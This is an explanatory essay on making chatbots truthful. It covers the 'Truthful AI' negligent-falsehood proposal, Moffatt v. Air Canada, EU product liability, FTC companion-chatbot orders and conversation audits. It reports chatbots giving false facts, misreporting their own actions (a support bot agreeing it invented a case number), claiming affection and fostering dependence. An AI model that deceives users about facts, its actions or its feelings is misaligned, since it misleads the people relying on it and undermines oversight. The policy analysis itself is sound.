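*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This rule would cover false credentials and much else.

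Evans and colleagues call a system honest if its statements match its beliefs, and truthful if they match the world. They prefer to regulate truthfulness because an inspector can check a statement without working out what a machine believes. A rule about honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded in training both for being honest and for saying something false could do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

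Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the last ferry leaves at 6.40, when it leaves at 5.40. An adjudicator would first check the timetable and then ask whether comparable chatbots could have avoided the error. The chatbot was negligent if others would have looked up the timetable or said that they didn't know, but not if the ferry company had published the wrong time. The required standard would rise as the technology improved.

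Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge particular statements after a complaint. Either could belong to a government, an industry or an app store.

This rule would not cover misleading statements that are literally true, so Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions. A user might ask whether independent auditors would judge that the chatbot had misled her in the last three minutes. The chatbot's answer would fall under the same rule, so a false reassurance would itself be a violation. However, current chatbots' answers to such questions are often worthless, as when Facebook's support chatbot agreed that it had invented a case number.

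Someone would have to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues fear that political interests could capture these adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that official answers could become beliefs nobody may question. In one of their examples, a health agency wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. An adjudicator who followed the official view at the time might have punished this true statement.

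They reply that the rule should target only egregious falsehoods and let AI systems present unorthodox theories if they label them as unorthodox. A scattered group like Wikipedia's editors could judge what is true, rather than a ministry, and the rule would not restrict what people say. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because people increasingly get their information from chatbots, and a government that controlled those answers would have little need to censor anyone else.

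The objection is much weaker for claims about a chatbot's own actions, since whether a complaint is on file is not politically controversial. A sensible first version of the standard would cover a chatbot's statements about what it has done, its qualifications and its company's policies, and leave theories about viruses for later.

People welcome some falsehoods, such as a compliment on a bad haircut. Evans and colleagues would let an AI system tell stories if it marked them as fiction, and let it decline to comment on the haircut, though most people would take that as criticism. They admit that the standard would be much weaker for a system's statements about itself, since nobody can yet check most of these directly. For example, a false "I love you" would be far harder to detect than a false "I filed your complaint".

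As of December 2026, this is still a proposal, although auditing tools such as Microsoft's ASSERT already compare chatbots' statements with a set of known facts.

### Making the company pay

Companies can be made to pay for their chatbots' false statements without any new standard. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

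In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline noted that its chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called the liability argument a "remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

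Moffatt didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive him, and the airline was liable even though the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Similar reasoning would help the bank customer if she missed a deadline because of a false confirmation. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt's case was unusually clear because he had a screenshot and a loss he could calculate exactly. Someone who spent two years believing that a chatbot loved her couldn't document or calculate her loss in the same way.

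Showing that a company was careless can also be difficult when nobody can explain why its model wrote something. Krook describes a proposed EU directive under which courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that a chatbot was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to some cases of dependence, though probably not to ordinary heartbreak.

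Companies may react to liability by withdrawing useful chatbots or making them refuse to answer. It seems tolerable if a chatbot answers a question about a ticket refund with "please ask our staff". It would be worse if chatbots stopped explaining medical letters.

### Inspecting whole conversations

Regulators can ask companies about all their chatbots' conversations, not just the few that end in a lawsuit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

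These orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can produce a public report or lead to later cases, but it can be slow. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, most of the chatbots it asked about would be obsolete by the time the report came out. The FTC has also warned, as Public Citizen notes, that many serious concerns about human-like AI fall outside its authority.

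Regular audits could be quicker if they follow conversations over time, as Narwane and colleagues suggest. "I'm glad you came back" is harmless in a single reply but may not be after 200 consecutive evenings, especially if the chatbot has also discouraged the user from going out. An auditor could use simulated users to hold the equivalent of several months of conversation with a chatbot, and track whether its claims of affection grow or whether it starts agreeing with things it used to question.

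Tests with simulated users would measure the chatbot's behaviour but not its effect on people, because simulated users don't become attached to anyone. Real conversations would show more, but they include some of the most private things people write. Companies already analyse them in bulk, as Anthropic and OpenAI did to estimate how many conversations were risky. Regulators could require companies to report the totals without seeing the messages themselves, and let independent auditors check the method on conversations that users had agreed to share. As a crude start, China already requires safety assessments to cover how long people use a service.

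### Which deceptions each limit would reach

| Limit | Identity | Inner states | Facts and actions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk class for deceptive systems | Yes | If the tests cover them | Yes | Proposal |
| EU ban on manipulation | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | In force |
| Limits on human-like design | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Mostly proposals, with some laws for children |
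| China's companion rules | Yes, for companions | Partly, through dependence and manipulation | Hardly | In force |
| California's false-credential law | Partly | No | Only health credentials | In force |
| Truthfulness standard | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Proposal |
| Company liability | If there is a provable loss | Rarely | If there is a provable loss | Existing law, with new EU rules from 9 December |
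| Audits of long conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to logs | Mostly a proposal |

Every limit in the table covers at least some deception about identity. Fewer cover false claims about facts and actions, but these are often easy to disprove by checking a timetable, register or log. There is no such record for checking a chatbot's claims about its feelings. An adult in Europe or the United States who believes that a companion chatbot loves her has little specific protection unless the belief leads to significant harm or an unfair sale. China's rules would protect her more, but they target her dependence on the chatbot, and a company could comply with much of them while leaving her belief intact.
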